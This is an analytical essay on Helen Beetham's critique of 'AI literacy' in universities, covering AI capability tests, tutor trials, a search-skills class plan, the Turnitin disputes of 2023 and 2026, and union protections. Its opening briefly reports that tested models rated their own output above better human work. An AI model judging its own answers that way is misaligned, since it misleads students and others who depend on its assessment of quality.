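The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The models also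 preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a student can't rely on a chatbot to judge whether its own answer is good enough.

Beetham was therefore wrong that the models had stopped improving, but she is still partly right that they are unreliable without supervision. Some of her arguments depend on that unreliability much more than others.

| Beetham's argument | Effect of more capable AI |
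|---|---|
| Asking how to use AI hides the question of whether to adopt it | None: the question of who decides remains |
| Adoption rescues a bad investment | Weaker: a useful product needs less help to find buyers |
| Literate users can't simply correct for errors | Mixed: there are fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot |
| AI turns expert work into data work | Mixed: models may need less human correction, but can replace more junior work |
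| Learners won't miss out | Stronger for prompting, weaker for supervising long tasks |

If models come to need little correction, Beetham's argument about expertise will change most. *After Expertise* assumes that models will keep needing experts to correct them, and cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that generative AI might raise productivity by less than 0.55% in a decade. If that assumption is wrong, her claim that models reward only expert users will fail. The threat to mass expertise would then be greater than she supposed, because employers would have less reason to train beginners.

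Universities would also find it harder to justify a degree by the salary it leads to. Beetham could instead appeal to the human right to an education that develops the whole person, on which she bases her response to UNESCO. That right still holds when a machine can write a better essay than a student, though it doesn't help the student repay a loan.

### Two trials of AI tutors

More capable models don't guarantee better learning, but *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports gains in a randomized trial of the company's own Gemini tutor. Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. The stronger students gained most. Beetham had told Vidal that no AI agent she had seen was very impressive at adapting to learners' needs. The trial counts against her doubts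 about what such tools can achieve, at least when a teacher leads.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial across 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials differed in country, in how students used the tutor and in what the researchers measured, so they can't show which difference mattered. Their results make it unreasonable to assume that adoption will help, or that it will harm. A university could try a tutor in some sections of a course and compare the results before buying it for everyone. If it gives every student the tutor from the start, it will have no comparison group and may never notice a fall in grades like the one Liu and colleagues found.

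## What she proposes instead: critical understanding and collective choice

Beetham wants students and teachers to study AI as a subject with a history and a politics, and universities to decide together which systems they will accept. She described this kind of teaching in a webinar on 10 April 2025 for Universities South Africa, which represents the country's public universities. According to Universities South Africa's *Who owns AI?* (2025), she began with the risks before turning to the literacy that might address them.

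It probably matters whether students learn about prompts or harms first. A student who starts with prompts is likely to take later warnings as advice on using a chatbot carefully, whereas one who starts with the harms can still ask whether to use it. Many courses still start with prompts. *Move beyond technical skills and embed AI literacy* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, criticizes much of universities' work on AI literacy for treating it as a set of technical competencies.

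Beetham suggested asking who owns an AI tool, what values its designers have built into it, and who profits and who pays the price. She gave her audience some material for the answers:

- Developers train models mainly on English text by people with good access to the internet, so minority languages and cultures are under-represented.
- Companies profit from users' data and from cultural archives that other people created.
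- Low-paid workers in the Global South refine the models' answers.
- Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, worked partly on cutting labour costs on plantations by moving "intelligence" from workers into machines.

Historians may well dispute how direct the line is from Babbage to ChatGPT, and a seminar could examine the evidence for it.

### What one class might do

In *Whose ethics?*, a follow-up to her December 2023 keynote, Beetham advised universities to stop promoting "prompt engineering" as an important skill. She thought it would matter about as much to graduate employment as writing HTML. Lecturers could instead work with librarians to update the teaching of search skills. Students would learn what search algorithms hide, how search companies make money, how to look for something when they don't yet know what it is, and how commercial interests and AI-generated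 text are making online search worse.

A two-hour class on these lines might go as follows:

1. Students put one question from their course to a library database, a commercial search engine and a chatbot.
2. They trace three claims from each set of results back to a named author, and note where the trail ends.
3. They find out who owns each service and how it earns money.
4. They compare what each service left out, such as research in other languages.
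5. They decide which service they would use for an essay, and which they would want the library to pay for.

The last step takes the class beyond personal study habits, especially if the librarian passes the answers to whoever chooses the library's subscriptions. A student who objected to using the chatbot could work from a printout of its answer.

Beetham offered her teaching ideas tentatively because she had not evaluated them with students. They are no better tested than most AI literacy courses. A university could compare two similar groups, one taught to search and one taught to prompt, to see which caught more errors in an unfamiliar subject.

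### Repurpose, rebuild, refuse

Her fullest list of proposals is in her May 2025 response to UNESCO. She addressed it to education leaders and sorted 21 measures under the headings "repurpose, rebuild and refuse". She didn't specify who should carry out each one, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Heading | Measure | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repurpose | Run activities that show where AI breaks down or makes things up | One teacher |
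| Repurpose | Design courses that examine AI's harms as well as its uses | A department |
| Repurpose | Build small models from open data, under public or community ownership | Several institutions together |
| Rebuild | Protect time for live writing, debate and practical work without data systems | One teacher, if the timetable allows |
| Rebuild | Keep valuable cultural material in offline archives and teach with it | An institution |
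| Rebuild | Keep AI lobbyists and AI-funded researchers out of education policy | Governments and sector bodies |
| Refuse | Turn down tasks that require a proprietary data system, unless there are alternatives | One person, at some risk |
| Refuse | Don't reorganise work around AI if it leaves staff overworked or less secure | An institution, under pressure from a union |
| Refuse | Avoid partnerships with the AI industry and investments in it | An institution |

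In *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*, Carrigan (2025) reproduced the "repurpose" measures and called them excellent. They are the easiest to adopt, because a lecturer can teach students about a chatbot's fabrications without anyone's permission.

The "refuse" measures are harder to apply. Beetham tells educators to refuse systems that "may be harmful, biased, unsustainable or unjust". Taken literally, this would rule out most computers, as well as the chatbots that her "repurpose" classes need. She presumably means that a university should refuse a system when its harms outweigh its usefulness in teaching, but she doesn't explain in her list how to make that judgement.

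Beetham doesn't want universities to ban students' private use of chatbots. In 2023 she called such bans "entirely counter productive". Laufenberg (2026), of La Trobe University in Australia, urges universities to move from prohibition to literacy, and compares the debate over student use to asking whether students should use the internet. That comparison doesn't count against Beetham's proposals, because most of the refusals she proposes concern what universities buy, collect and require.

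### The Turnitin opt-out of 2023

Beetham's best example of collective refusal involves Turnitin, an American company whose software checks students' work for copying. In spring 2023 it announced a tool to estimate how much of an essay AI had written. Wonkhe's *It looks like you’re trying to assess a student* reported that Turnitin would switch the tool on for every customer on 4 April. Universities couldn't test it first or opt out.

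That July, Beetham wrote that UCISA, a membership body for technology staff in UK education, had negotiated an opt-out and that many universities took it. Accounts from the time support her. Techzine's *Universities doubtful about Turnitin’s new AI detection tool* reported that UCISA had worked with Turnitin on a temporary opt-out. On 5 April, McMahon and Hutt (2023), in *Use of AI (Artificial Intelligence) detection tools in Turnitin*, told staff at the University of Manchester that the university was opting out "along with the majority of UK universities". The University of Greenwich's *Our decision to opt-out of using Turnitin’s AI detection tool* describes a decision made with other institutions and supported by Jisc and UCISA.

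Turnitin said only 2% of its customers had asked it to hide the AI score, according to the Australian student newspaper Honi Soit. Both accounts can be true, because Turnitin has thousands of customers around the world. If they are, most institutions outside Britain accepted the default.

The opt-out let universities delay their decision about the detector. Manchester objected on practical grounds, because Turnitin hadn't explained how the tool worked or how it had calculated its accuracy, and the launch fell at the start of the assessment period. The university kept the option of turning the tool on later. Institutions then made their own decisions. Woods (2023), in *Important Update on Generative Artificial Intelligence for Staff*, announced that Aberystwyth University would turn the detector off at the end of September, citing false positives and the anxiety they caused students. The University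 of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) lists cost, unreliability and bias as the reasons the Canadian university dropped it two years later. Jisc (2025) found no major developments in detection technology, so the universities that waited in 2023 had lost little.

### A larger test in 2026

The same sector bodies faced Turnitin again in July 2026, over its plan to change its user agreement on 14 July so that it could use students' work to improve or develop AI tools. Piatt (2026), in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*, told staff at the University of Sussex that sector bodies had intervened the day before and that Turnitin had paused the change for 60 days. By 23 July Turnitin had ruled out any change during the 2026–27 academic year.

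In *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays*, Dickinson (2026), who works for York's students' union, explains that individual consent was no protection because students can't meaningfully agree to Turnitin's terms when their course requires them to submit work through it. This is a practical example of Beetham's point about power, because a student could understand every clause of the agreement and still have to accept it to get a degree.

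Turnitin denies using students' work to train generative AI and says it has no plans to do so. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* that the company also says it may use anonymised work to improve its detection and assessment tools. Dickinson replies that anonymising an essay does nothing about copyright, and that "no plans" isn't a contractual guarantee. Turnitin will now redraft the terms with UCISA, and the new version could take effect from September 2027.

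Universities responded to the same assurances in different ways. The University of Southampton's *Turnitin* (2026) announces that Southampton won't renew its contract, because Turnitin still intends to revisit the changes. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports a similar decision at UCL, one of Britain's largest universities. Some other departures had little to do with the dispute. The University of Sussex's *Summer headlines from Educational Enhancement* (2025) shows that Sussex had decided a year earlier to stop marking in Turnitin, and the University of Westminster first cites the inconvenience of running two submission systems.

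| University | Decision | Connection with the proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton | No renewal after 2026–27; courses starting from 14 September 2026 don't use Turnitin | Main reason |
| UCL | Phasing out Turnitin's Feedback Studio for submission and marking during 2026–27 | Main reason |
| Aberystwyth | Lobbied with UCISA; under contract until July 2027 and considering Blackboard | Strong objection, no final decision |
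| Loughborough | Welcomed Turnitin's assurances | Accepted the company's reply |
| Imperial | No change in 2026–27; still talking to Turnitin | Waiting for the new terms |
| Sussex | Stopped using Feedback Studio for submission and marking | Decided before the dispute |
| Westminster | Retiring Feedback Studio when its contract ends in July 2027 | Wanted a single system |

Collective pressure achieved more in a day than any number of well-informed students could have. But conditions were favourable because the universities shared a supplier and a deadline, and they won only a postponement, although Aberystwyth and UCISA had lobbied against the changes. It is also hard to refuse AI altogether. Southampton's guidance directs staff to replace Turnitin with Blackboard, another commercial platform, and Woods had warned in 2023 that AI was becoming embedded in both Blackboard and Office 365. A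 university that leaves Turnitin therefore still has to read Blackboard's terms.

### A code of ethics and models of their own

Beetham wants the sector to agree in advance what it will accept, instead of reacting to each supplier. In her 2023 review she proposed turning the Russell Group's promise to share good practice into a code of ethics and practice that universities would write independently of the AI industry. She suggested drawing on the EU's early draft rules for high-risk systems.

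A useful code would have to be specific. It might say that no member will sign a contract that lets a supplier train AI on students' work without the students' separate consent. A lecturer could point to that rule when a supplier changed its terms, and it would pass Beetham's own test of telling people what to do and who will support them. A general agreement that AI should be "ethical" would only repeat what she criticised in the Russell Group's principles. But universities that couldn't agree whether to trust Turnitin would probably struggle to agree on data labour or energy use. Hauck makes a more modest suggestion, that sector bodies such as Jisc and Universities UK could provide shared starting points for universities now writing separate policies.

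Beetham also wants universities to build AI models, or help build them, so that people have an acceptable system to choose. She argued in *Whose ethics?* that universities couldn't otherwise check the quality of the training data or trace how a model reached its results. She overstated the legal case by writing that EU rules treat all AI in education as high-risk, when they treat only particular uses that way.

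The practical case is uncertain too. Simon Buckingham Shum of the University of Technology Sydney had objected that universities lack the resources for their own infrastructure. Beetham replied that they could contribute to public projects alongside libraries and museums, as in Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands, and that some open models could already run on a laptop. She admitted that she didn't fully understand the technical challenges, and gave no costs.

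Running an open model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, and a university that ran one on its own computers could keep students' essays away from an outside supplier. But it would still be relying on whatever the original developer did, including any use of copyrighted text or badly paid data workers. Only a model trained from the start on properly licensed data, by decently paid workers, would answer all of Beetham's objections, and it would cost much more. A narrower tool may be more realistic. In Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026), Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London imagines a group of universities building its own detection software and controlling the data. He notes that a single university's tool couldn't easily spot an essay copied from a student elsewhere.

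Working together can also spread AI. Jisc has used the sector's combined buying power to renew a licence with Adobe that includes AI tools, and presents the deal as a way to secure sustainable prices and consistent terms. Jisc's *Working together on digital solutions is the sector’s strongest move* describes a joint programme with UCISA and others to align negotiation and purchasing. So the organisations that could enforce a code of ethics are also making AI easier to buy. In 2023 Beetham accepted that the sector might not be able to avoid some relationship with the big commercial models, and thought it should negotiate that relationship collectively. Her 2025 list rejects partnerships with the industry, so it is much harder to reconcile with a deal like Adobe's.

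### Three other answers

Other critics of AI literacy share many of Beetham's concerns but disagree about whether to keep the term. The Open University's *A framework for the Learning and Teaching of Critical AI Literacy skills* (2025), by Mirjam Hauck and two colleagues, keeps it and makes criticism of AI part of what students learn. Students consider who owns a model, how companies exploit workers in the Global South, and who holds power over AI around the world. Beetham's three questions from the webinar would fit easily into this framework.

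The framework still leaves most of the work to individuals. Under it, a student who finds bias in an answer should challenge the chatbot about it and write more inclusive prompts, and staff should "upskill themselves". The framework links AI's carbon footprint to "over reliance/excessive use", as if the main problem were students using it too much. According to one line, teachers should prepare students for "individual and collective decisions" about using AI, but there is no example of a collective one. The framework also aligns itself with the first three Russell Group principles, which Beetham had criticised for the same reason.

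However, according to Hauck, the Open University's Senate approved AI principles in February 2026 that make critical AI literacy one of their organising commitments. A senate can make much broader commitments for a university than a lecturer can, including about what it buys.

Doug Belshaw prefers the plural, "literacies", because he thinks people learn them by taking part in a community. In an open-source software project, for instance, a newcomer has to learn how to program and also how members document code and discuss changes. In *Literacy practices*, he argues that a standard marking scheme can't measure this kind of learning, and that evidence of taking part would be better. Stephen Downes objects that literacy is the same skill for a child and an engineer, who differ only in degree. He thinks adding ethics to the definition is a way to sneak in particular values. Belshaw answers that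 every form of literacy already contains values, and that it is better to make them explicit.

In *AGI isn't “coming”*, Belshaw credits Beetham with championing this view of literacy for years. He agrees with her that calling AI literacy a skill each person needs hides the companies and business models behind the systems. He also agrees that education can't solve the problem without safeguards and changes to companies' incentives. But he wants schools and universities to begin now, with teachers and students investigating AI together in each subject and families involved. The two debated the term “AI literacy” on Beetham's podcast in July 2025. Their writing differs mainly in emphasis, as Belshaw writes more about learning to live with these systems and Beetham more about keeping some of them out.

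Miriam Reynoldson would drop the term "AI literacy". In The Mind File's *Against AI literacy*, she argues that literacy is about communication, and that people use generative AI to avoid reading, writing and drawing for themselves. She supports what people mean by "critical AI literacy" but would remove "AI" from the name, since critical literacy has existed for about half a century. She doesn't oppose every use of AI. Some of her students have used it as a temporary support while learning academic writing, though she more often sees students use it in good faith and produce worse work. She considers bans "entirely symbolic and unenforceable".

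Her definition weakens her argument here. She counts media literacy as real because people need to interpret news and websites, and they now need to interpret AI-generated text too. A student trained in critical literacy would know to ask who wrote a reference and why, but might not suspect that the source doesn't exist. Reynoldson is more persuasive about the label. Universities could use an ordinary class on sources to teach students that AI-generated references can be fake, without creating a new literacy or framework.

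### Protecting people who refuse

When Beetham asks educators to refuse tasks, she risks placing responsibility on individuals, as she accuses AI literacy of doing. A lecturer on an hourly contract who declines to use an AI marking system may not get any more hours, while a professor with a permanent job risks much less. When an audience member asked in 2023 what individual educators could do, Beetham replied that much of her talk had challenged the idea that individuals can act ethically without supporting infrastructure. In her 2025 response, she calls for solidarity among students, educators and organisations, but says little about who would protect the first person to refuse.

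American unions are trying to write that protection into contracts. In a 2026 agreement, Eastern Illinois University promised its staff union that it would make no layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI and would use the technology to support employees' expertise, according to an American Federation of Teachers toolkit (AFT, 2026). The university can still adopt AI, and because the promise covers only layoffs that result directly from it, the university could leave posts empty when people retire or blame cuts on its budget. Even so, the staff can enforce the agreement, which they could not do with a competency framework.

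Other unions had made demands but not yet won them when these accounts appeared. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes how the union at Rutgers University surveyed its members and, in late April, gave management a proposal covering freedom from surveillance and a say in decisions about technology. In June, *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reported that a union-backed bill to stop California State University from replacing teaching staff with generative AI was getting closer to reaching the governor. In September, *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reported that unions at the University of Pittsburgh and Pennsylvania's state universities wanted similar protections.

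The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) acknowledges that colleagues have diverse views on AI. It calls for the academic Senate to have authority over the subject, and for each teacher to decide which technologies to use in class. These demands are compatible if the Senate controls what the university buys and teachers control what happens in their own courses. But the Senate might vote to buy a chatbot for everyone, in which case the collective choice Beetham argues for would produce the result she opposes. A vote by students, nearly all of whom already use AI, might well have the same result.

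Her proposals therefore need some protection for people who lose the vote. In *Whose ethics?* she thought it reasonable to require students to use generative AI when an assignment teaches them how it affects their writing or asks them to examine its biases. In most other cases she wanted universities to offer an alternative, which she called "spaces of principled refusal". Durham's policy for its Common Awards already offers students something similar.
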